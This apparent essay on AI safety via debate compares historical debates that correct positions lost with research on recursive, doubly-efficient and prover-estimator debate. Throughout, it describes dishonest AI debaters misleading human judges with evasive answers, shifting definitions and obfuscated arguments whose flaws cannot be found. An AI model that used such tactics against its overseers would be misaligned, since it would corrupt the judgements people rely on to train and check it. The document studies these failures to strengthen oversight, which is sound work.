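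Accounts of the aftermath differ. Wali (1982), in *Chandrasekhar vs. Eddington*, says that astronomers rejected the work for many years because Eddington had ridiculed it, and *Asteroseismology across the HR diagram* (2022) says that the work took decades to be widely accepted. But MacTutor reports that, apart from the direct rebuttals, publications mostly left out Eddington's objections or put them in footnotes. Chandrasekhar seems to have lost the argument much more clearly at the meeting than in the scientific literature. *Anderson and Stoner Published White Dwarf Mass Limits Before Chandrasekhar* (2011) explains that Wilhelm Anderson and Edmund Stoner had found a mass limit for white dwarfs before him, using a simpler model of a star, and that Stoner's figure was about 20% higher.

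At another meeting in Paris that summer, Eddington spoke against the theory for an hour, and the chairman declined to let Chandrasekhar reply. AI debate would have removed two of Eddington's advantages, because both sides get equal turns and neither has a reputation. But his conclusion would still have appealed to the many astronomers who found it more satisfying that all stars should end quietly as white dwarfs.

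### The Monty Hall problem

In September 1990 a reader sent a puzzle to Marilyn vos Savant, a columnist for *Parade*, a magazine that came with American Sunday newspapers. A game show contestant picks one of three doors. There is a car behind one and a goat behind each of the others. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other doors to reveal a goat, then lets the contestant switch to the remaining door. Should the contestant switch?

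Vos Savant said yes, because switching wins two times out of three. The puzzle is named after Monty Hall, who hosted a similar show. Suppose the contestant picks Door 1. The car is equally likely to be behind any door, so each row of this table has a probability of one third.

| Car is behind | Host opens | If the contestant stays | If the contestant switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | Door 2 or Door 3 | Wins the car | Gets a goat |
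| Door 2 | Door 3 | Gets a goat | Wins the car |
| Door 3 | Door 2 | Gets a goat | Wins the car |

The answer to the Monty Hall problem depends on a rule that is easy to miss, which is that the host always opens another door and always avoids the car. Most people think that two closed doors must mean even chances. They would be right if the host had opened one of the other doors at random and happened to find a goat. In that case, there are six equally likely combinations of where the car is and which door the host opens. The two in which he reveals the car are ruled out. Of the remaining four, staying wins two and switching wins two.

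John Tierney reported in *The New York Times* in July 1991 that about 10,000 people had written to vos Savant, nearly 1,000 of them with doctorates. By her count, 92% of the letters from the general public and 65% of those from universities said she was wrong. People who agree with a column are less likely to write in, so the share of all readers who disagreed was probably smaller. The rule that the host must always offer a switch was also not explicit in the original question. Vos Savant replied that almost all her critics had understood the game as she did but insisted that the chances were even.

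Unlike the other audiences, vos Savant's readers could check the answer at home with three cups and a coin. A contestant who always switches should win about 67 of 100 games, compared with about 50 if the chances were even. She listed the possible cases in a later column, but many readers remained unconvinced. She then asked mathematics teachers to have their classes play the game, and the results supported her. Even the mathematician Paul Erdős refused to accept the answer until he saw a computer simulation, according to his friend Andrew Vázsonyi.

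A short proof that anyone can verify may therefore still fail to convince people at first, especially if the person explaining it, unlike the students in the group experiments, has to wait months to try again.

### A debate on global warming

On 14 March 2007, Intelligence Squared US, a public debate series in New York, put the motion "Global warming is not a crisis" to a live audience, which voted before and after the debate. The novelist Michael Crichton, the atmospheric scientist Richard Lindzen and the biogeographer Philip Stott spoke for the motion, and the climate scientists Brenda Ekwurzel, Gavin Schmidt and Richard Somerville spoke against it.

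| | For the motion | Against | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 29.9% | 57.3% | 12.8% |
| After the debate | 46.2% | 42.2% | 11.6% |

The climate scientists started with almost twice as much support as their opponents and finished behind. Their position did not seem implausible at the start, since most of the audience already agreed with it. They lost the support of listeners who had agreed with them, whereas Bretz and Chandrasekhar failed to persuade listeners of an unfamiliar truth.

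Whether that position was correct depends partly on what counts as a crisis. Someone could accept all the climate science and still agree with Crichton that poverty was more urgent. The factual part is clearer. A month earlier, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had concluded that greenhouse gases from human activity had very likely caused most of the warming since the mid-twentieth century. By 2021 it called the human influence on warming unequivocal.

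That conclusion rests on temperature records, physics and climate models that no audience could check in one evening. A speaker can cast doubt on any of them in a sentence, but replying takes longer, much as Kovařík and Carey's model of stalling predicts. Still, we can't tell from the vote which argument changed people's minds, or whether charm did, and nobody asked the audience again a month later.

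### How the cases compare

| Case | Who judged | Why the claim seemed implausible | Decisive step | Could they check it then? | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bretz, 1927 | Government geologists | Landscapes form slowly | Enough water, released suddenly | Only by visiting the region, and the source was missing | Lake Missoula and giant ripples, by the 1960s |
| Wegener, 1926 to 1928 | Mostly American geologists | Continents seemed fixed | Continents can and do move | No | Evidence from the ocean floor, 1960s |
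| Chandrasekhar, 1935 | Astronomers | Stars above a certain mass had no known end | The relativistic formula for pressure | Most of them couldn't, but quantum physicists could | Physicists' rebuttals, 1935 to 1942, and later observations |
| Monty Hall, 1990 to 1991 | Magazine readers | Two doors suggest even chances | The host never reveals the car | Yes, by listing cases or playing | Proof at once, and trials for many doubters |
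| Global warming, 2007 | A New York audience | Most found it plausible at first | Human activity caused most of the warming | No | Scientific assessments for the cause, but "crisis" remains partly a judgement |

Bretz's and Wegener's arguments were incomplete when they lost, and some of the doubt was reasonable. A careful listener in 1927 could have concluded that something very violent had carved the scablands and that nobody yet knew where the water came from. A judge who has to name a winner can't easily record that answer. More debate might have helped Bretz, since Pardee already knew about the lake, but Wegener needed a survey of the ocean floor, which debate couldn't provide.

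Chandrasekhar and vos Savant had complete arguments, so their defeats are more relevant to AI debate, which relies on a capable debater being able to show a weaker judge why a true answer is true. Vos Savant's readers needed another way to see the same proof, but most of Chandrasekhar's audience couldn't assess the disputed physics however he presented it, and would have done better to ask Bohr who was right.

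### The losers nobody remembers

All five cases are famous because the losing side was right, or at least had the better evidence. Most surprising claims that lose debates are wrong, and people forget them unless the mistake was spectacular.

In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, which he detected as faint changes in the brightness of a spark or a glowing screen. Dozens of scientists reported seeing the effects. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory and secretly removed a prism that the experiment needed, but the observers went on reporting the same results.

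In the 1960s, Soviet chemists led by Boris Derjaguin reported a thick form of water, later called polywater, that formed in very narrow glass tubes and boiled at a much higher temperature than ordinary water. American chemists published measurements in 1969 that seemed to support the claim. Denis Rousseau then found that polywater's infrared spectrum closely resembled that of his own sweat, and in 1973 Derjaguin conceded that impurities explained the results.

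In March 1989, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. Physicists objected that no known mechanism allowed this "cold fusion" and that enough fusion to produce the reported heat should have released deadly radiation. Other laboratories couldn't reliably reproduce the heat, and by November a US Department of Energy panel had found no convincing evidence for cold fusion.

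The arguments over cold fusion in 1989 resembled the earlier ones over continental drift. Both ideas had confident supporters, contemptuous critics and no accepted mechanism, so a listener would have had trouble using expert ridicule to judge which was right. Tests were what separated correct claims from false ones. Removing the prism should have destroyed the N-ray effect, but observers still reported seeing it. Geologists did find the giant ripples that Bretz's flood should have left.

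The famous cases also don't show how often correct positions lose. Suppose scientists make 1,000 surprising claims, of which 50 are true. If experts at first reject 10 of the true claims and 930 of the false ones, they have rejected 20% of the true claims, but only about 1% of the claims they rejected are true. If they instead reject 40 of the true claims and the same 930 false ones, they have rejected 80% of the true claims, and about 4% of the claims they rejected are true. In either scenario, a historian could find five true claims that experts had at first rejected, so finding five wouldn't show whether experts rejected 20% or 80% of the true claims.

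History leaves out other cases. Some true claims may have lost and never recovered, so nobody knows to count them. Others won too quickly to be remembered as debates. Physicists accepted X-rays within weeks of Wilhelm Röntgen's announcement in 1895, even though a ray that photographs the bones in a living hand is a counterintuitive idea.

The five cases show that a correct position can lose before intelligent and even expert judges, and they illustrate some of the ways this happens. To estimate how often it happens, researchers need a full set of debates with known answers, including all those the correct side won.

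## How narrowing a dispute to one step can help the honest side

When Bretz sieved the soil near the scablands, his listeners could settle part of an argument about a giant flood by looking for pebbles. Recursive debate requires this kind of narrowing. The debaters pick one disputed part of an argument and debate that, then pick a disputed part of the new argument, and so on until they reach a claim the judge can decide directly. Whoever wins that claim wins the whole debate.

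Narrowing a dispute can help the honest side by moving the verdict from a claim on which the judge's intuition is wrong to one on which it is right. A judge may give only a 10% chance that the water level stays the same when floating ice melts, yet be almost certain that the ice weighs the same after melting. If the debate ends on the claim about weight, the honest debater no longer faces odds of 9 to 1 against, and the judge doesn't have to suppress a first impression about the water level, which people find hard.

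### Counting primes by halves

Irving and colleagues explain the idea with prime numbers. Suppose the question is how many primes there are up to 1,024. The answer is 172, but Alice says 173. Few judges can tell by intuition which is right.

Alice must now say how many primes are in each half of the range. The true counts are 97 from 1 to 512 and 75 from 513 to 1,024. Her two figures have to add up to 173, so at least one of them is false. If she says 97 and 76, Bob disputes the 76, and Alice has to split the upper half in the same way. Each round halves the disputed range, so after ten rounds a single number is left, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. If that number is 1,023, Alice has to claim that it is prime, and the judge can refute her by dividing it by 3 to get 341.

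The judge has done ten additions and one division. A judge who started out sure that the total was 173 would reach the same verdict, since none of these steps depends on how plausible the total looks. Doubling the range adds only one round, so twenty rounds are enough for the first million numbers. If Alice had said 172, she could have given true figures every time, and Bob would have ended up disputing a true statement about a single number.

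Bob has a much harder job than the judge, because he has to know which half contains the false count.

### Playing on instead of evaluating

Go shows how a debate can work without an expert judge. Suppose AlphaZero, a program that plays Go far better than any person, suggests a move that looks terrible to an amateur. To judge the move directly, the amateur would need to be roughly as strong as the program. But a second copy of AlphaZero can play the best reply it can find, and the two copies can continue to the end of the game. The amateur can then count the score, which doesn't depend on their opinion of the first move.

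Halving also shows how a judge who can only make quick checks can, in the PSPACE result, settle questions that would take a computer longer than the age of the universe to answer. To check a simulation of a billion steps, for example, Alice gives its state at the halfway point and at the end. Bob says which half contains an error, and they repeat the process on that half. After about 30 rounds they disagree about one step, which the judge can check.

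The theorem assumes a judge who never makes a mistake and two debaters who have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. The debaters must also be able to describe each stage of the computation briefly enough for the judge to read. The halving method for simulations fails if the steps involve chance, because a dishonest debater can choose the random outcomes so that each step looks plausible while the final result is extremely unlikely. Irving and colleagues don't expect real AI systems to solve every problem the theorem covers.

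They also want debaters to be able to admit that a question is too hard, as Bretz's listeners could have done in 1927. In Go, Alice might claim that nobody can settle a position within 100 moves. The two then play on, and Bob tries to win quickly while Alice tries to delay. If Bob hasn't won after 100 moves, Alice has justified her answer.

### An inference full of unknown words

The paper's example of a disputed lemma tests whether a judge can decide a final question without understanding it. In it, the debaters have narrowed their argument about a huge proof to four statements from category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics.

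1. A forgetful functor has, as its left adjoint, the free functor from sets to groups.
2. There is only one such forgetful functor.
3. A functor can have only one left adjoint.
4. There is only one free functor from sets to groups.

Alice accepts the first three statements and rejects the fourth. A judge who has never heard of a functor can see that she is wrong, because the reasoning is the same as in "The heir is the king's eldest child, there is one king, and he has one eldest child, so there is one heir." Alice can't go back and reject the earlier statements one after another, because she began by saying where the *first* mistake in the proof was.

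Unfamiliar words may even help the judge here, because the students in Plymouth made mistakes when they had an opinion about the conclusion, and few people have opinions about functors. But the judge still relies on the debaters to challenge any false premise, and might miss a flaw in an inference that looks as simple as this one.

Irving and colleagues also worry about long debates. They imagine one of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time. The theorem still holds for such a judge, much as an amateur can check a Go game one move at a time, but they suspect people working this way would make more mistakes.

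### Why OpenAI's researchers added rules

In early experiments in 2019, Barnes and colleagues let debaters write more or less what they liked, in statements of up to 350 characters. They first planned to have online workers judge the debates, then switched to more capable judges who could question the debaters. The debates remained unreliable even when very smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. They set the target this high because judges should get nearly every debate right if honesty has a built-in advantage.

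It was hard to get a clear answer from the dishonest debaters. In a debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice were denser in some places than in others. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand what "varying" density meant and replied with another question. Judges lost track of who had answered what. Dishonest debaters also often broke the problem into claims that were each true but together pointed to the wrong answer. An honest debater who spent the debate attacking this breakdown did worse than one who got the chance to present a case.

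So the team made narrowing compulsory. Under their rules at the end of 2019, a debate went as follows.

1. Both debaters write an argument made up of two to four claims.
2. Each debater objects to the other's argument. An objection can target one claim or the way the claims fit together.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection they receive.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of a new round, and the debaters drop everything else.
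5. When no challenged objections remain, or the debate reaches a fixed number of rounds, the judge decides the last round. Whoever wins it wins the debate.

The researchers hadn't decided who should pick the objection in step 4, so they let the dishonest debater do it, which makes the test harder. They told judges to assume one debater was completely honest, so that clear evidence of a lie would settle the debate.

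### The ice cube under these rules

A debate about the ice cube might open with these arguments.

| | Honest debater: the level stays the same | Dishonest debater: the level falls |
|---|---|---|
| First claim | A floating cube pushes aside its own weight of water. | The bubble makes the cube push aside more water. |
| Second claim | The air in the bubble adds almost no weight. | The bubble escapes when the ice melts. |
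| Third claim | The meltwater weighs what the ice did, so it fills the same space. | The cube then pushes aside less water, so the level falls. |

The honest debater objects to the dishonest side's first claim, because the bubble only makes the cube float higher. The dishonest debater can't concede this without losing the argument. But the dishonest debater can object to any of the three honest claims and then choose which dispute to continue, so the honest debater has to be ready to defend them all.

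If they dispute the third honest claim, the final question is whether ice weighs the same after it melts. Jefferson Lab's *Frostbite Theater*, a series of short science videos, explains that it does, and most judges will accept this easily. If they dispute the second claim, the final question is how much the air weighs, which is about as much as a grain of rice.

A clever dishonest debater will attack the first claim by saying that a bigger cube pushes aside more water whatever it weighs. In the new round, the honest debater can ask the judge to imagine taking the cube away and letting water fill the hole. The surrounding water would hold that water up, and it pushes just as hard on the cube. Since the cube floats, it must weigh the same as the water that would fill the hole. The dishonest debater replies that a big stone raises the water more than a small one.

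That is true, but only because stones sink. The honest debater objects with the example of the empty box on a loaded raft. If the dishonest debater challenges this, the final question is whether the box would push the raft much deeper, and intuition probably favours the honest side on that question. The judge can then rule correctly while still feeling that the level ought to fall, and the honest debater will get the training reward.

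Barnes and colleagues didn't claim to have reached this point reliably. They were still testing most of their rules within the team, because they kept finding easy ways to break them.

### Questioning an earlier copy

Narrowing the dispute made vague claims a more effective trick. A few hundred characters leave little room for definitions, so a dishonest debater could decide later what a claim meant.

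In one of the team's physics debates, a debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, and water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the total amount of displaced water doesn't have to. If it means the ice and the air together, the displacement stays the same. The debater used whichever meaning avoided the current attack, and explaining this to the judge took too many words.

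Cross-examination is meant to stop this. The honest debater can question a copy of the opponent saved just after it made the claim, before it knew which part would be attacked. For example, the honest debater might ask whether "the iceberg" includes the air. If the copy says no, the honest debater attacks the step from the ice's displacement to the spilling water. If it says yes, the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks, because the air escapes instead of sinking. If copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the answers a debater quotes.

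An earlier experiment by Irving and colleagues suggests that making the liar commit to an answer helps the honest side. Two programs disagreed about which handwritten digit an image showed, and took turns revealing up to six pixels in total to a third program, the judge. The honest side won 89% of the time when the liar had to name a digit at the start, and 74% when it didn't.

In theory, cross-examination also extends debate beyond PSPACE to a class called NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions would be far too long for the judge to read. But it may be hard to use in training. Barnes and colleagues note that it rewards a debater for giving answers that its opponent can't predict but its own copies can, although all of them are copies of the same system. They think such a game has no stable solution.

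### Doubly-efficient debate

The 2018 theorem assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power, which real debaters don't. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents rules under which an honest debater with limited power can beat a dishonest one with unlimited power.

Suppose a problem takes $T$ steps to solve, some of which call for human judgement. The honest debater must do work proportional to $T \log T$, only slightly more than solving the problem directly. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with $T$. In the simplest version with cross-examination, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

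Another version allows for disagreement among human raters. In the paper's example, Alice reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves one out and predicts that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its method. If Bob disputes this, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

This only works well if small errors in the individual judgements don't add up to a large error in the conclusion. In the proof, a number $K$ limits how much such errors can grow, and the number of judgements needed increases with $K^2$. Even when that number doesn't grow with $T$, it can be very large. With $K = 1$, the formula in the published rules gives roughly 20 million judgements of the disputed step, because the proof wasn't designed to keep the figure low.

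The main advantage for a surprising truth is that the honest debater doesn't need to be more powerful than the liar. But there must be a complete argument that people could check step by step if they had enough time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls this a significant sacrifice, because in recursive debate the debaters only have to spell out the parts they dispute. This requirement isn't a problem in the ice cube debate, where the whole argument is a few lines long. The rules also depend on people judging the disputed step correctly. In their slides, Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave for future work the questions that people systematically get wrong.

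### Later rounds as corrections

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, gives a different reason for having several rounds. In the PSPACE result, the judge is always right about what they see, and each extra round lets them settle harder questions. Demski assumes that the opening arguments will probably mislead the judge, and the later rounds are there to correct this.

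His argument assumes that "defeaters have defeaters". A defeater explains why a proposal or an argument is bad. If every bad argument has one, including every bad objection, then an honest debater always has a reply. In the ice cube debate, the bubble story convinces the judge at first, but then the judge learns that the bubble made the cube float higher. The dishonest debater objects that air has weight, which sounds convincing until the honest debater gives the figure.

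Demski proposes that the judge score each statement when it is made, assuming nobody will refute it. A debater gains one point for an objection that looks decisive, and the debater it defeats loses two. Objecting is therefore worthwhile only if the objection is more than twice as likely to succeed as the opponent's reply. This means an honest debater should object when lies are hard to defend, and a liar who has been refuted should concede.

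The assumption doesn't rule out convincing but false objections to true arguments. If a dishonest debater can always find another such objection, whoever speaks last wins. Demski later added a note conceding that the judge then can't tell honest from dishonest play, and that he had little argument for preferring his scoring system.

The judge's task also differs between the two accounts. Under the 2019 rules, the judge can accept unchallenged claims and decide one narrow point without believing that the water level stays the same. Demski's judge considers each claim on its merits and has to be persuaded. This is a better fit for people who start with the wrong intuition, but it limits debate to answers that the judge can recognise as correct after rejecting the misleading arguments.

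### What the honest side needs

Narrowing works only if the honest debater finds the flaw. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) points out that this may take far more computing power than inventing the flawed argument did. A single error is easiest to hide in an argument that needs all of its claims to be true. If one of three claims is false, an honest debater who guesses will find it a third of the time. If the debate goes ten rounds, with one false claim among three in each round, guessing will lead to the error only once in 59,049 debates. A dishonest debater can exploit this weakness with an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument whose flaw neither debater can locate.

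The judge also has to be right about the final question. Suppose a judge would be right 99% of the time about the weight of melted ice, 90% about the weight of air and 60% about floating objects. A dishonest debater who can choose the dispute will always choose floating objects, so the debate is only 60% reliable. That is still enough for training to favour the truth, but 45% wouldn't be. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) suggests letting debaters block the kinds of claims that people are likely to get systematically wrong. Some disputes may not narrow to a question the judge can answer, because the decisive step rests on expertise that nobody can put into words.

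Finally, the judge has to accept that one refuted step is enough to reject the whole argument. In competitive debating, a team loses credit for every point it fails to answer, but in AI debate refuting one point has to be enough, or the debate would have to cover everything. Irving and colleagues worry that if a debater makes one moving point and one weak point, and the opponent shows that the weak one was misleading, the judge may still believe the moving one. In the ice cube debate, a judge might agree that the bubble pushes aside no extra water and still vote for "falls" because something escaped.

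The rule can also be unfair to a true conclusion that rests on many separate pieces of evidence. Schuchert could have refuted several of du Toit's 51 resemblances between Africa and South America without disproving continental drift. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if its defender has overstated their confidence in it.

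Li and colleagues have the debaters agree at the start on how the claims combine. Suppose a conclusion is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the conclusion is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers don't support it, so Bob has about a one in four chance of finding one if he picks a paper at random. If Alice says that only 50 papers support it, a single mistake could overturn her conclusion, and Bob's chance may be as low as one in 50. Under Li and colleagues' rules, Alice loses if her argument is this sensitive to a single error. This rule protects the judge from a hidden mistake, but it also excludes true conclusions whose only known proof needs every step to hold, unless the proof has few enough steps for Bob to search.

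## Long arguments in which nobody can find the flaw

An honest debater can be sure that an answer is false and still not know which step of the argument for it is wrong. Narrowing the dispute then fails, because it requires the debater to pick a step to attack. *Debate update* (2020) reported that dishonest debaters could often construct such arguments about its physics puzzles. Barnes and Christiano had found ways to deal with evasive and ambiguous debaters, but had no fix for this problem.

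The obfuscated arguments problem arises when an argument has a few wrong steps among so many that checking some of them is unlikely to find an error. The dishonest debater doesn't know where the errors are either, so cross-examination can't reveal them. The honest debater can truthfully say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

### A number that must have factors

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two large primes. No known method can find those primes in a practical amount of time, yet a computer can quickly show that they exist. Primes have properties that a computer can test without looking for factors. For example, dividing $2^{p-1}$ by an odd prime $p$ always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ by 15 leaves 4, which shows that 15 isn't prime without finding its factors, 3 and 5.

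Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater answers yes, based on a test of this kind, and defends the test in two steps, claiming first that a certain lemma is true and then that the lemma implies the test is correct for such numbers. The dishonest debater picks a number $X$ and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$ and none above it.

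The honest debater knows that one of these two claims is false, but anyone who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number. In the earlier debate about the primes up to 1,024, Bob could count the primes in each half. Here he can only guess, and he would have to guess right about a thousand times in a row to reach a factor. The dishonest debater can likewise say that one of the steps in the honest proof must be wrong, though nobody knows which.

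Barnes and Christiano don't believe that this example would defeat debate. The two arguments look very different, and the honest debater might persuade the judge that checking a proof about a test is much easier than factoring. If so, the honest debater's failure to find a factor isn't evidence of anything, but the dishonest debater's failure to find a mistake in the proof is good evidence that it has none. Barnes and Christiano think the arguments about physics are harder to tell apart, and point out that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

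### Why a stalemate favours the familiar answer

The judge needs to tell an obfuscated argument from a sound one, but a sound argument can also be long and depend on every step being correct. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater says probably has no flaw and the other says probably has one. Checking a single step rarely helps, because it will almost always be correct even if the argument is obfuscated.

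Suppose an argument has 30 steps and that, if its conclusion is false, exactly one of them is wrong. The judge checks a step at random and finds nothing wrong. This was certain to happen if the conclusion is true and had a probability of 29/30 if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.03. A judge who gave the conclusion a 10% chance now gives it 10.3%. After $m$ different steps have passed, the ratio is

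$$\frac{30}{30-m},$$

which exceeds nine, the amount needed to overcome odds of 1 to 9, only when the judge has checked 27 of the 30 steps. A judge who checks fewer will rule for whichever answer seemed likelier at the start. This does no harm when the familiar answer is true, but a surprising truth will lose.

It also explains why the judge and the honest debater may never find a step they clearly disagree about. A judge who is 90% sure that one of the 30 steps is wrong, but has no idea which, will give each step a 97% chance of being right.

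### Small doubts about many steps

If a conclusion needs $n$ steps, and the judge independently gives each a probability $p$, then the probability that they all hold is $p^n$.

| Number of steps | Each step 96% likely | Each step 99% likely | Each step 99.9% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66% | 90% | 99% |
| 30 | 29% | 74% | 97% |
| 100 | 2% | 37% | 90% |

The independence assumption matters a lot. If all 30 doubts come from one source, such as a suspicion that the debater is making up physics, the steps are either all right or all wrong, and an argument at 96% per step is 96% likely to be sound. If the possible errors never coincide, an argument with 30 doubts of 1% is 70% likely to be sound, and one with 30 doubts of 4% could have no chance of being sound.

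A conclusion can also be true when the argument for it fails. If the judge returns to their prior in that case, an argument with a 29% chance of being sound raises the probability of a conclusion from 10% to $0.29 + 0.71 \times 0.10$, or about 36%. The same argument raises a conclusion from 90% to about 93%. The judge rejects the first conclusion and accepts the second, even though they treated every step the same way.

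Barnes and Christiano drew out two honest arguments about their puzzles as branching trees of claims. Each tree had about 30 claims when less than half of it was written out. The honest and dishonest debaters were never further apart than about 100% and 96% at the ends of the branches. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater on one of these final questions, which Barnes and Christiano call "probably unreasonable". In a third honest tree, about icebergs, they wrote more than 20 claims and reached the end of only one branch. They thought the honest side would probably lose if the judge had to rule on one of the claims as it stood.

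The demand for 99% confidence comes from comparing probabilities that are both close to 100%. Barnes and Christiano couldn't simply give the win to whoever put more probability on the truth, because a debater who always says 99.99% would then beat one who correctly says 98% in 98 cases out of 100. They used a logarithmic scoring rule, which punishes overconfidence. If the honest debater gives a claim probability $h$, the dishonest debater gives it $d$, and the judge gives it $p$, the honest debater comes out ahead when

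$$p\,\log\frac{h}{d} + (1-p)\,\log\frac{1-h}{1-d} > 0.$$

With $h = 99.9\%$ and $d = 96\%$, the judge has to be more than 98.9% sure that the honest debater's claim is true. A judge who is 97% sure will rule for the dishonest debater, and few people can tell whether they are 97% or 99% sure of a claim about buoyancy.

### Which arguments are still safe to trust

Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could verify any claim with an argument people could follow step by step, however long, but they concluded that this was too optimistic. A judge can trust an argument only if debaters could find its flaws by searching at random, either because it is short enough or because it would take many flaws to overturn it. In complexity theory terms, limiting debaters to realistic computing power reduces what debate can verify from PSPACE to MA, the class of problems whose proofs are short enough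 to write out in full. They believe that many important decisions have no argument that is short enough or robust enough.

Writing out the full argument, as doubly-efficient debate requires, avoids the problem but can take a very large number of steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that an AI system may reach the answer through shortcuts much briefer than any version people could check. Suppose its reasoning has 1,000 steps and each would take 1,000 simpler steps to explain to a person. The full explanation has a million steps, while a debate that expands only the one disputed step needs about 2,000. But if neither debater knows which of the first 1,000 steps is wrong, the opponent may have to expand them all, which brings the total back to about a million.

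The same post suggests letting the opponent pose related problems that it has constructed so that it already knows the answer. In the factoring case, Bob could multiply two large primes of his own and ask Alice whether the result has any factors below some number. If she can't answer, there is little reason to believe her claim that RSA-2048 has none below $X$. The post reports that the idea works in some cases and fails in others. It's hard to see how the opponent could construct such a problem for a question about geology.

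### Asking the opponent for probabilities

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a different remedy, called prover-estimator debate. The opponent only has to say how likely each claim is to be true, rather than find the flaw, and the other debater has to show that those probabilities are wrong. The July 2026 revision of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes the debate as follows.

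1. Alice, the prover, answers the question. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer to the question is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She also breaks the current claim down into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 on it.
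5. When they reach a claim simple enough for a person, human judgement settles it.

Alice earns a reward in each round if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and Bob loses the same amount. Her reward in round $k$ is

$$r^k\, s\,(v - \hat p).$$

Here $\hat p$ is the probability Bob gave the current claim when it was first raised. $v$ is 1 if the claim comes out true when the subclaims are drawn at random using Bob's new probabilities, and 0 otherwise. Alice chooses $s$, which is 1 if she says Bob's probability was too low, −1 if she says it was too high and 0 if she makes no complaint. In the last round, the human verdict replaces $v$. The rounds count down to zero and $r$ is less than 1, so later rounds carry more weight. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if her answer matches one drawn from Bob's first estimate.

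Suppose Alice says that the water level stays the same when the ice cube melts, and Bob gives this a 10% chance. Alice says his estimate is too low and offers the honest side's three claims from the earlier ice cube debate, the last of which is that the meltwater weighs as much as the ice did. If Bob calls all three nearly certain, his own probabilities imply that she is right, and she gets a reward for the contradiction. If he gives the last claim a low probability, she makes it the subject of the debate, and a judge who knows that melting doesn't change the ice's weight rules against him.

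Bob wins when nobody can find the flaw in Alice's argument. In the factoring debate, he can say that exactly one of her two claims is false and that each has an even chance of being true. Alice can gain only if she knows which way he is wrong, and she doesn't. If she makes $q$ claims, one of them false, and neither debater can tell which, Bob gives each a $1/q$ chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, where he is off by only $1/q$. If she does the same in the next round, he is off by about $1/q^2$.

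### What the theorem guarantees

The guarantee for an honest Alice needs her to know the answer to every subclaim. Her argument must also be stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims can't add up to a large error in the conclusion. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most $\epsilon$ of differing from the truth, the conclusion has a probability of at most $\rho\epsilon$ of differing from it. When both conditions hold, and $r = 1/\rho$, her expected reward in a debate of depth $d$ is at least

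$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}},$$

whatever Bob does. The second half of the theorem protects against a dishonest Alice and doesn't need stability. For every strategy she might use, Bob has one that keeps her average reward close to $1/\rho^{d+1}$ times the share of questions she answers correctly. His strategy needs more computing power than hers, by a factor that grows with $2^{3q}$. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and over a billion for ten, so she has to present them a few at a time.

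The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but the procedure it uses to construct one needs the correct answers and can't be run in practice, so training would have to find Bob's strategy some other way. The guarantee also holds on average over many questions. It assumes that Bob can adapt to Alice, so the paper recommends updating Bob several times for every update to Alice. The paper's original version defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error and joined as authors.

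An argument that needs all of its $n$ claims has $\rho = n$. With 30 claims, Bob can give each one only a 3% chance of being false and still give the conclusion a 90% chance of failing. If the conclusion is true, his estimate for it is badly wrong, but Alice can't point to a subclaim where he is off by more than 3%. Splitting the argument into halves doesn't help, because $\rho$ is then 2 in each of five rounds, which multiplies to $2^5 = 32$. An argument that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion has a $\rho$ of only about 4 if a majority is enough.

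### Do surprising truths have stable arguments?

Some long arguments, such as du Toit's case for continental drift, could survive the refutation of several points. But the judge must also accept the rule for combining the evidence, and Schuchert granted many of the resemblances between continents without accepting drift. Chandrasekhar's calculation of the maximum mass of a white dwarf, by contrast, fails if the relativistic formula for pressure doesn't apply inside the star.

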